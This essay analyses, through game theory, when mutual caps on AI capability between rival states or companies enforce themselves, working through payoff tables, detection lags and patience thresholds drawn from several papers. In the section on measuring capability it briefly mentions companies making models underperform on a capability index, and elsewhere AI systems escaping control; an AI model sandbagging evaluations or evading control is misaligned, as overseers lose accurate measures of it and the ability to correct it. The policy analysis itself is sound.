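# When mutual caps on AI capability enforce themselves

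## What a capability cap is and what makes an agreement enforce itself

A capability cap is an agreed limit on how capable the parties' artificial intelligence (AI) systems may be. The parties could be the companies that build the most advanced models, or the states where those companies operate. Each party may still use its systems and improve them up to the limit, but it gives up the chance to be the first to exceed it.

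Caps are part of a wider debate about slowing AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of progress. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone. Countries would face the same difficulty under an agreement. A national government can punish a company that breaks a rule, but no authority above the United States and China can punish them. A cap between them lasts only if each does better by keeping it than by breaking it, given how the other will respond. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing.

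### Caps, pauses, pacing and limits on inputs

A pause stops capability from growing beyond its present level, while pacing limits how fast it grows. Daniel Eth, quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to leaving a rocket engine off the back of the car. A cap lets the parties advance as fast as they like until they reach a set limit. It then acts as a pause until they raise or drop the limit.

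*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models pacing between two firms. Each firm chooses a development speed from zero (a pause) to one (a race at full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate between zero and one. If either firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing firms that start below the threshold develop at full speed until they reach it, then match its rate, so the threshold acts as a rising cap on capability.

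One plan can combine a cap, pacing and a pause. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the research group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. According to Gan (2026) in *Agreements Have a Clock*, they reach an agreement in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Nations also hold growth to one doubling a year through tradable limits on computing power, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The ceiling at expert level is the cap, the limit on yearly growth is the pacing, and the five years at the ceiling are the pause.

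Limits on inputs restrict what goes into a system instead of what the system can do. Proposals usually limit computing power, because AI chips are expensive, specialised and easier to count than abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A fixed limit on computation caps capability only loosely, because better algorithms and data let developers get more ability out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research, without which the capability possible under the limit would rise over time.

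A cap on capability itself requires a way to measure capability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a single index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. It expects some companies to try to make their models underperform on the index, and says auditors could probably detect this. It also considers a narrower rule that would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A company could then own a stronger model as long as it didn't use that model in its own research. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, bases the limit on danger instead of a score. Developers would pause together once one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model.

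### Why rivals might want a cap, and why each might break it

The main reason for a cap is that if a company loses control of a very capable system, the damage may reach its rivals and everyone else. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that developers will fail if they lack the time, at each stage, to make sure that the next generation of systems is safe. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, but writes for himself.) Racing is also expensive. In Gan's worked example, each of two countries gains 1.5 units of value when both hold back instead of racing, 0.9 from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from avoided development costs. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so they show how the two gains add up but are little evidence of their real size.

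A party might break a cap because it is tempted by what it could gain. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say that a company that is first can win customers who find it costly to switch, and get early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. They add that these advantages do not always exist and that late entrants often do better, in which case the temptation is weak. For a state, the prize may be strategic control. In Gan's example, control is worth four times as much as everything else a country values about surviving, though he says no evidence guides his choice of that number.

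A party with no wish to win may still breach a cap out of fear that its rival will. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the US would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) treat his answer as an example of the "assurance dilemma", the difficulty of knowing whether an adversary will keep its word.

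### Four payoffs and three games

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, represents these motives as four numbers for each party. T is a party's payoff if it breaches while the rival complies, R if both comply, P if both race, and S if it complies while the rival breaches. Each cell of the table lists party A's payoff first and party B's second.

| | B complies | B breaches |
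|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | R, R | S, T |
| **A breaches** | T, S | P, P |

T − R measures the temptation to break the cap, and P − S measures the loss from complying alone. A dominant strategy is one that does best whatever the rival does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own. The order of the four payoffs determines which equilibria exist, and three orders matter for caps. The tables below rank each party's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

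In a prisoner's dilemma, T is above R, R above P, and P above S.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaches** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Party A gets 4 from breaching and 3 from complying if B complies, and 2 from breaching and 1 from complying if B breaches. Breaching is therefore a dominant strategy for A, and likewise for B, so mutual breach is the only equilibrium, although both parties would prefer mutual compliance. Gan's example has this form, with T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Two countries that both breach get 1.0 each, whereas they would get 2.5 each if both complied.

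In an assurance game, which writers also call a stag hunt or trust dilemma, R is above T and P is above S.

| Assurance game | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A breaches** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither strategy is dominant here. Compliance is the best answer to compliance and racing the best answer to racing, which gives two equilibria, and the outcome turns on what each party expects. Askell and colleagues express the expectation as a probability p that the rival will comply. A party should comply if

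p × R + (1 − p) × S > p × T + (1 − p) × P,

which in an assurance game means that p must exceed (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]. In a prisoner's dilemma no value of p is high enough.

In Carlsmith's illustration of two countries racing to superintelligence, which of the two games they are playing can depend on how each government values the outcomes. He supposes a 50 percent chance of extinction if your own country builds it alone, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. He puts no values on the outcomes, so this example assumes 0 for extinction, 100 for a world led by your own country, 50 for a world led by the rival and 75 for a shared order. It also assumes that in a race each side is equally likely to be first. Then R = 67.5, T = 50, P = 35 and S = 20. This is an assurance game, and your country should comply if it thinks the rival at least 46 percent likely to do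 so. If your government instead regards a world led by the rival as no better than extinction, and values the shared order at 50, the same probabilities give T = 50, R = 45, P = 25 and S = 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers disagree about which payoff ordering fits AI, partly because they disagree about values of this kind.

In chicken, T > R > S > P. Both parties racing is the worst outcome for each, so a party would rather tolerate a breach than race in response.

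| Chicken | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A breaches** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, every equilibrium in which neither party randomizes its choice has one party breaching and the other tolerating it. The more a party trusts its rival to comply, the more it expects to gain by breaching. Askell and colleagues exclude games of this type when they argue that trust helps cooperation.

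### What can hold an agreement together

An outside enforcer can hold parties to a cap by changing their payoffs. For example, a government can remove a company's temptation to breach by fining it more than T − R. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that OpenAI has argued that democratic governments must determine the rules, "not private companies acting alone". Carlsmith points out that no international body has the powers over states that a government has at home, and he doubts that creating one would be desirable, given the dangers of concentrating so much power. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would use sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt forbidden projects. Such a coalition could act as an outside enforcer towards smaller states, but its two leaders would have no outside enforcer, so their own compliance must rest on something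 else.

A capability cap could enforce itself because each party has an interest in complying. In an assurance game, the payoff from mutual compliance (R) exceeds the payoff from cheating on a compliant rival (T), so a party that expects compliance wants to comply without any threat, even if the parties will never meet again. Evidence about the rival's conduct still matters because it raises p, the probability the party assigns to the rival's compliance.

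If T exceeds R, a self-enforcing cap depends on the expected response of the other party. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) formalizes this idea. Each party decides for itself whether to continue the agreement, and it stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of the gains from continuing. No outsider judges breaches, assesses damage or imposes penalties. A party that breaches the agreement bears a loss because the other party changes its behaviour afterwards, for example by racing from then on. A cap is self-enforcing if the parties comply out of direct interest or because of the expected response, but not if it relies on an outside enforcer.

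Gan relaxes Telser's conditions slightly. His two countries pay for monitoring that can publish a truthful finding of a breach, but they alone decide what to do about it. Let q be the probability that such a finding comes in time. A country that breaches then gets P with probability q and T otherwise, and it prefers to comply if R is at least q × P + (1 − q) × T. Solving for q gives

q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

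With Gan's payoffs that is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent, so monitoring that misses two breaches in three can be enough to deter one. Detection counts only if it comes in time, because Gan is concerned with breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the cap that is meant to win a lead before the rival can respond. The response window is the time a compliant party has to act before the breakout becomes decisive, and detecting a breach after the window closes is no more useful than missing it. Even when q is high enough, mutual racing remains an equilibrium of Gan's game. Two countries that expect each other to race will race, so they may never adopt a cap that would enforce itself once in place.

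### When a threat counts

The threat of a response deters a breach only if it is credible, meaning that carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest when the time comes. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), who studied unwritten contracts between firms and employees, followed the game theorist Robert Aumann in treating the equilibria of a game as self-enforcing agreements, but counted only "perfect" equilibria. In a perfect equilibrium, each party's plan must be its best course at every point that play could reach, including the moment after a breach, so an agreement that rests on a bluff does not qualify.

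The threat to race is credible if a compliant party would prefer to carry it out after discovering that its rival has breached the cap. At that point, the party can resume development and receive P, or keep waiting and receive S, so the threat is credible when P exceeds S. This holds in Gan's example, where resuming is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. In chicken, S exceeds P, and a rival that knows this can breach the cap without fearing that the other party will resume development.

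A more dangerous race can therefore work against a cap as well as for it. Askell and colleagues list a worse outcome from mutual defection among the factors that encourage cooperation, and lowering P does make compliance more attractive if everything else stays fixed. But it also weakens the threat to answer a breach by racing. In Gan's example, P equals the chance of surviving a two-sided race times 3, minus 0.8 in costs. He sets the risk of catastrophe in such a race at 40 percent. If that risk rises above about 53 percent while the other inputs stay the same, P falls below S, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken, and a country that discovers a breach does better to keep complying than to race.

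## One-shot models: how large the prize for breaking a cap must be

In a one-shot model of a cap, each party chooses once whether to comply or breach, without seeing the other's choice, and neither can respond afterward. Because no later penalty offsets the gain from a breach, the cap can hold only if each party's payoff from mutual compliance (R) is at least as large as its payoff from breaching alone (T). Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI meets that condition. Models that build the payoffs from separate quantities show where a prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game.

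### The case for racing

People who want their country to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct this reasoning before they argue against it. They define AGI as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. Advocates of racing believe that developers can build AGI soon, and that whoever controls it while rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. On this view, a country's security depends on who builds AGI first, and at least one rival is already racing or soon will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay circulated widely in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

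Supporters of racing add that AGI would speed up economic growth and medical progress, so delay would postpone these benefits. They also doubt that delay would make AI much safer, because safety researchers may need the most capable models to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing the development of these models would slow safety research too. Finally, AI systems may begin to speed up AI research itself, which could quickly turn a small lead into a decisive one.

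Critics of a moratorium can point to what rivals do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, responded by citing the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

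A decisive advantage raises T and lowers S, and R stays low if waiting brings little safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racing view with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, which makes racing the better choice whatever the rival does. A 2026 RAND Corporation report has the prisoner's dilemma in its title, though its model also lets beliefs about costs and timing vary.

### Danger as a reason to comply

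*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main premises of the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. It argues that these premises make a race self-defeating. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, rival states would have reason to attack the project before it finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it, and the very fast progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to work out how to keep control. Even a system that stayed under control would put so much power in so few hands that liberal democracy might not survive.

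Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it alone. Their illustrative payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, an assurance game by a wide margin. Of the three dangers, war and loss of control support this conclusion most strongly, because both would hurt the government that breaches the cap and so lower T. Concentrated power would hurt citizens, but the leaders who would hold it may count it as a gain.

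They also give an example in which a state that puts its own survival first still races. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers no better than extinction. It races because racing carries the lower chance of the worst result. With these preferences, it would hold back only if it thought China at least 90 percent likely to do the same.

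These arguments depend on the danger of a lone breach. Suppose a party values life without superintelligence at 0, a safe victory at V and a catastrophe at −D, and a lone breach ends in catastrophe with probability r. Breaching against a compliant rival is then worth (1 − r)V − rD, which is negative when r exceeds V / (V + D). If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the risk must exceed 50 percent before compliance is the better reply. If catastrophe is four times as bad, the threshold is 20 percent, and if it is nineteen times as bad, 5 percent. The harm from losing the race to a rival doesn't affect this comparison, because the rival is complying. That harm lowers S, the payoff from complying while the rival breaches, so a party needs more confidence that its rival will comply.

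Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach an assurance game in steps, changing one payoff at a time.

| Argument | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: the case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
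| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

The danger of a race takes up the largest part of their argument but doesn't change the game, because they subtract it only from P, which plays no part in the choice between T and R. Some of the risks they list, such as AI systems escaping control or falling into the wrong hands, would also threaten a country that raced alone, so they could have subtracted those risks from T too.

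The argument for the lower T in the third row is that dominance may require a large lead, not just a narrow one. Such a lead may be hard to get, since rivals can steal a model or sabotage a project, and how long leads last in practice is an empirical question. With T equal to R, racing is still at least as good as complying whatever the rival does, and complying is as good as racing only if a party is certain that its rival will comply.

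Only the last step makes compliance strictly better against a compliant rival, and it is the most open to objection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise R because cooperation and deterrence limit the risks they have described, and that cooperation includes verified and enforced agreements. But deterrence and enforcement work by penalizing a breach, which lowers T. If a cap depends on them, it is not an assurance game until they are in place. The size of the jump from 3 to 5 doesn't matter, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs.

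### How bad losing control must be

Roussel and colleagues ask how costly an uncontrolled superintelligence must be before two states prefer a moratorium. Their preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, uses four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the cost of losing control, and σ is technological uncertainty.

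A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W. In a catastrophe, both get −C. A catastrophe has a 15 percent chance of happening if the winner raced and no chance if the winner paused. Racing raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on σ. When two equally capable states both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If one of them races instead, its chance rises to 82 percent at σ = 0.1 and to 68 percent at σ = 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas a larger σ means that racing improves a state's chances less.

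Let L be the chance that a state loses when both states make the same choice, and let B = 0.15 / σ. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1,

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

For two equal states L is one half, which gives these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Joint pause is stable from | Pausing is best whatever the rival does from |
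|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

When W is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0. C = 1.6 then means that catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below a safe defeat as a safe victory is above it. A government that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe has C = 0 and races. Below the lower threshold, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the two thresholds, they play an assurance game called Trust. Above the higher threshold, both pause, an outcome called Safe Harmony.

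A capability gap makes a joint pause harder. If σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner leads by 0.2, it would win 88 percent of contests in which both states made the same choice. The laggard then has little to lose by cutting corners, and it will join a pause only if C is at least 3.6, more than twice the threshold for equal states. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races (the fourth situation, Subversion), so a cap between unequal states depends mainly on the laggard.

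The thresholds also depend heavily on the 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. They add that median forecasts of human extinction are closer to 5 percent. With a 5 percent risk, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a joint pause between two equal states would be stable only if C were at least 2.9.

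Another limitation is that the model's moratorium is in effect a careful contest. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely, so two equal states with W = 1 each expect a payoff of 0.5. A cap that kept superintelligence from being built at all could be worth more or less than that, depending on how a government values the world as it is.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium may be closer than people assume because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but C is a ratio, and none of them shows how governments weigh a catastrophe against the advantage of winning.

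### Payoffs from their parts

Gan gives formulas that make it possible to ask the same question about the prize itself. Y is what a country gets from surviving, apart from any strategic control. Z is the value of full control, and χ is the share of it that the country keeps if both sides comply or both race. The probability of catastrophe is p₀ if neither country advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do, and a catastrophe wipes out both Y and Z. Developing costs c, and pausing costs d. The payoffs are

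R = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d

T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c

P = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c

S = (1 − p₁)Y − d

Gan sets Y = 1, Z = 4 and χ = ½. The probability of catastrophe is 0.1 if both countries comply, 0.2 if one breaches and 0.4 if both race. The cost is 0.8 for developing and 0.2 for pausing. If no catastrophe occurs, a country that breaches alone gets Y + Z = 5, so T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Each country gets 3 if both comply, so R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. Each also gets 3 if both race, so P = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that complies alone gets only Y, so S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

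Subtracting R from T shows what the temptation consists of:

T − R = (1 − p₁)(1 − χ)Z − (p₁ − p₀)(Y + χZ) − (c − d).

The breaching country gains the half of control that it would otherwise have left to its rival, worth 1.6 after allowing for catastrophe. Against this it sets 0.3 for the extra risk to what it already had and 0.6 for the extra cost of development. The remaining 0.7 is the temptation. The loss from leaving a breach unanswered has a similar form:

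P − S = (1 − p₂)χZ − (p₂ − p₁)Y − (c − d),

which comes to 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The next table changes one input at a time, for both countries, and keeps the others at Gan's values.

| Input | Gan's value | Chicken | Assurance game | Compliance dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁, risk when one country advances | 20% | – | above 34% | – |
| Z, value of control | 4 | below 2.67 | – | below 2 |
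| Y, value of survival | 1 | above 3 | – | above 8 |
| c, cost of development | 0.8 | above 1.2 | – | above 1.5 |
| p₂, risk when both advance | 40% | above 53% | – | – |
| p₀, risk when neither advances | 10% | – | – | – |

The game becomes an assurance game only if a lone breach becomes more dangerous. When p₁ passes 34 percent, T drops below R. P stays above S, because a rival's lone breach has also become more dangerous for the country that keeps to the cap.

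Lowering Z, the value of control, weakens both the temptation to breach and the reason to answer a rival's breach. As Z falls, answering a breach stops being worthwhile at 2.67, but breaching while the rival complies stays worthwhile until Z reaches 2. Between those values the game is chicken. Below 2, each country complies whatever the other does, because control is no longer worth the risk and expense of seizing it.

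If useful systems below the cap raise Y, they weaken the temptation only slightly. A country keeps Y after a successful breach as well, so each extra unit of Y lowers the temptation by only 0.1, the difference in catastrophe risk between complying and breaching alone. T and R are equal at Y = 8, but answering a breach stops being worthwhile at Y = 3. A benefit that ends when the cap breaks, such as shared research or access to the other country's market, would add to R alone, and 0.7 of it would remove the temptation.

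Making the cap itself safer isn't enough either. Even if p₀ were zero, R would rise only to 2.8, short of 3.2. Supporters of racing would choose inputs that make a breach more attractive. If waiting did not improve safety, a lone breach would carry the same 10 percent risk as a joint pause, and T would rise to 3.7.

Unequal shares of control recreate the laggard's problem. A country that expects 70 percent of control gets R = 3.22, slightly more than its T of 3.2, and would comply if its rival did. The country left with 30 percent gets R = 1.78 but would still get 3.2 by breaching, so its temptation to breach is about double what it would be under equal shares.

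Much of the dispute over which game states are playing therefore depends on p₁, which nobody has measured. It could be low, because a country that advances while its rival waits has no competitor close behind and could take the time to be careful. It could also be high, because a secret breakout has to succeed before the rival notices, and secrecy keeps out the outside experts who might spot a mistake.

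### How sure a party must be of its rival

Suppose the risk after a lone breach is 40 percent, the same as in a two-sided race. T is then 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2 and S is 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.4, while R and P remain 2.5 and 1.0. Askell and colleagues' condition then requires confidence of (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)] = 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds, that the rival will comply. A party that sees even odds of its rival complying expects 1.45 from complying and 1.6 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both sides keep the cap.

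The required confidence changes quickly with the risk. At p₁ = 35 percent, just inside the assurance game, it is 92 percent. If p₁ and p₂ are both 50 percent, it is one third. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs require only 11 percent, so they think verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. Strictly, the required level depends on R − T and P − S, although they say that it falls as the gap between joint compliance and a joint race widens. In Gan's original example, joint compliance is worth two and a half times as much as a joint race, yet no level of confidence is high enough.

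Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when R is far above T. If both parties are racing and one stops alone, its payoff falls from P to S, in this example from 1.0 to 0.4. Stopping alone lowers a party's payoff whenever P exceeds S, which is also the condition for a credible threat to answer a breach by racing. A party that would carry out that threat will therefore not be the first to stop racing. To leave the race, both must stop at about the same time, each expecting the other to do so. Katzke and Futerman suggest that one state could commit to comply if the other does, or that inspections could give both the confidence they need.

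The parties may also disagree about the risk. Suppose country A puts p₁ at 40 percent and country B puts it at 20 percent. A is in an assurance game and would comply if it trusted B. B, with T = 3.2, gains from breaching whether or not A complies. If A knows what B believes, it races, and mutual racing is the only equilibrium. If A doesn't know, it should comply only if it thinks the chance that B both shares its fears and will act on them is at least two thirds.

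A can't rely on B's statements about danger to judge whether B is worried, because B does better if A complies in both cases. A worried B gets at least 2.2 instead of 1.0, and an unworried B gets 3.2. Either kind of government therefore has reason to say that it takes the risk seriously. A would learn more if B did something an unworried government would be unwilling to do, such as opening its data centres to inspectors before an agreement starts.

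Roussel and colleagues treat C as a single known quantity and leave differing beliefs to future work. Katzke and Futerman write that it might be enough for two states to show each other that they are reliably rational, but this works only if both states are in an assurance game. A rational government that puts the risk of a lone breach at 20 percent will break the cap. If new evidence raises its estimate to 30 percent, it will still break the cap, because T is then 2.7, which is above R. Without the threat of a response, it has no reason to comply until its estimate passes 34 percent.

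## Repeated games: patience, time horizons and slow detection

Parties to a cap choose whether to keep or break it with every new training run and annual budget. If each can see what the other did earlier, a party that breaches now can lose something later. A cap can then hold even when T exceeds R. Whether it does depends on how much the parties care about the future and how quickly they notice a breach.

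### How patient the parties must be

Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which the two parties play the same prisoner's dilemma in every period. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 next period is worth 90 now. Suppose both parties follow grim trigger, a strategy of complying until they see a breach and then racing for ever.

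A party that always complies gets R in every period, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A party that breaches gets T once and then P in every later period, because both sides now race. That is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ),

and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the gain from the breach while it lasts. The denominator is what the breaching party loses per period once the rival responds. As in the one-shot game, the threat to race is credible as long as P exceeds S.

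With Gan's payoffs (T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0), δ must be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 0.32. This is only an illustration, because Gan's numbers are totals for a whole agreement and the calculation treats them as payoffs per period. At δ = 0.5, permanent compliance is worth 5.0 and a breach 4.2. At δ = 0.2, compliance is worth 3.1 and a breach 3.45, so the cap fails.

The 32 percent figure matches the chance of timely detection that countries need in Gan's game. In both games, the payoff from a breach is a weighted average of T and P, and the weight on P must be large enough to make the breach unattractive. In Gan's game that weight is the probability of getting caught, and in the repeated game it is the weight a party gives to the future. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium in the repeated game, however patient the parties are.

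### When a breach goes unseen

So far the rival has noticed a breach after one period. If it takes k periods, the breaching party collects T for all k of them before the race starts. The condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

| Periods before the rival notices | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

The last requirement is less strict than it looks if periods are short. If a period is a month, a discount factor of 0.91 means a party values next year's payoffs at only 32 percent of this year's. Most governments and companies are more patient than that.

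Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the condition for time that runs continuously. If r is the discount rate and Δ is the detection lag, the time between the start of a breach and the rival's response, grim trigger sustains an agreement when

rΔ ≤ ln [(T − P) / (T − R)].

With Gan's payoffs the right-hand side is 1.15, so a party that discounts the future by 10 percent a year would keep the cap even if its rival needed eleven years to notice a breach. Fearon adds that states would have no enforcement problem if they could detect and answer a breach instantly, because a breach would then gain them nothing.

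Both parties must meet the condition, so the one with the worse terms decides whether the cap holds. Suppose an uneven cap gives one country 2.9 per period and the other 2.1, instead of 2.5 each. The disadvantaged country needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 (1.1 / 2.2) if its rival notices a breach after one period, and at least 0.94 if its rival notices after twelve.

### What shortens the horizon

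Ordinary impatience is thus a small obstacle to a cap. A larger one is the chance that the relationship will end, because a party has no reason to fear a response that never comes. If the game ends with probability h after each period and a party would otherwise discount by β, its discount factor is

δ = β × (1 − h).

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses this fact to set the time horizon in a laboratory game. Players complete at least five rounds, and from then on each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives a discount factor of 0.8.

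The next table uses Gan's payoffs, monthly periods and β = 0.99, which is a discount of about 11 percent a year.

| Chance each month that the game ends | Longest detection lag at which the cap holds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 113 months |
| 2% | 37 months |
| 5% | 18 months |
| 10% | 9 months |
| 20% | 4 months |

Political turnover is one reason to expect a cap to end early. A leader who cares only about results while in office, and who has a 25 percent chance each year of losing it, has an annual discount factor of at most 0.75. Even a government that is secure at home has less future cooperation to lose by breaking the cap first if it expects the rival's next government to drop it.

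In theory, a cap with a known end date cannot enforce itself. In the last period nobody can respond to a breach, so both parties breach. They can foresee this in the period before, so they have no future cooperation to protect and breach then too. The same reasoning runs back to the first period. Fearon gives this argument little practical weight, because it fails under small changes, such as the parties being unsure when the last period will come. Even so, a cap with a fixed expiry date is more exposed to breach than one the parties expect to renew.

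Lack of money can shorten a company's time horizon. A company with a 10 percent monthly chance of bankruptcy would keep the cap only if its rival would notice a breach within nine months. Financial trouble can also raise T, since a better model might bring in the investment that keeps the company alive.

A belief that decisive AI is close has a similar double effect, bringing forward the expected end of the game and making the present prize larger. Economists have studied the second effect in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) finds that firms are often more tempted to undercut the agreed price when demand is high, because a firm that cheats then wins more sales. Cartel members can respond by agreeing on a lower price, which leaves less to gain from cheating. The equivalent for AI would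 be to loosen the cap as the prize grows, though a looser cap gives less protection.

### RAND's model of a race that ends with AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the US research organization RAND Corporation, studies a game that ends when one of two countries builds AGI. The report first considers a game in which each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive a payoff of A, and the other will receive B.

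If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c, which stands for accidents, misuse and conflict. In the notation used for caps, the payoffs are

R = (A + B) / 2

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = (A + B) / 2 − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c.

Let G = (½ − x)(A − B) be a country's expected gain from improving its odds by accelerating alone. Then T − R = G − c, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if G > c and a coordination game, specifically an assurance game, if G < c.

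For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, then G is 1.6. A cost of 1 gives T = 6.6, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3.4, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A cost of 2 lowers T to 5.6, below R, so compliance becomes the best reply to compliance.

Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI because they assume the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under that assumption, P − S equals G and is therefore always positive. They acknowledge that the strategies could change if a second accelerating country added to the danger, as it does in Gan's example.

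In the repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with probability h and ends the game with the payoffs above. (The report uses p for the chance that AGI does not arrive.) If AGI does not arrive, each country collects an interim return from its existing AI. This return is R′ if both hold back, P′ if both accelerate, and T′ for a country that accelerates alone.

If each country must choose one pace and keep it until AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable when

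(G − c) × h / (1 − h) < R′ − T′.

In a prisoner's dilemma the left side is positive, so a country that holds back must earn more in the meantime than one that accelerates alone. With grim trigger, the condition can be rearranged as

c + (R′ − P′) × (1 − h)² / h > hG + (1 − h)(T′ − R′).

The left side is what a country loses by starting a race, which is the shared cost plus the better interim returns it would have had in later rounds. The right side is what it gains in the round of the breach, which is improved odds if AGI arrives at once and a higher interim return if it doesn't.

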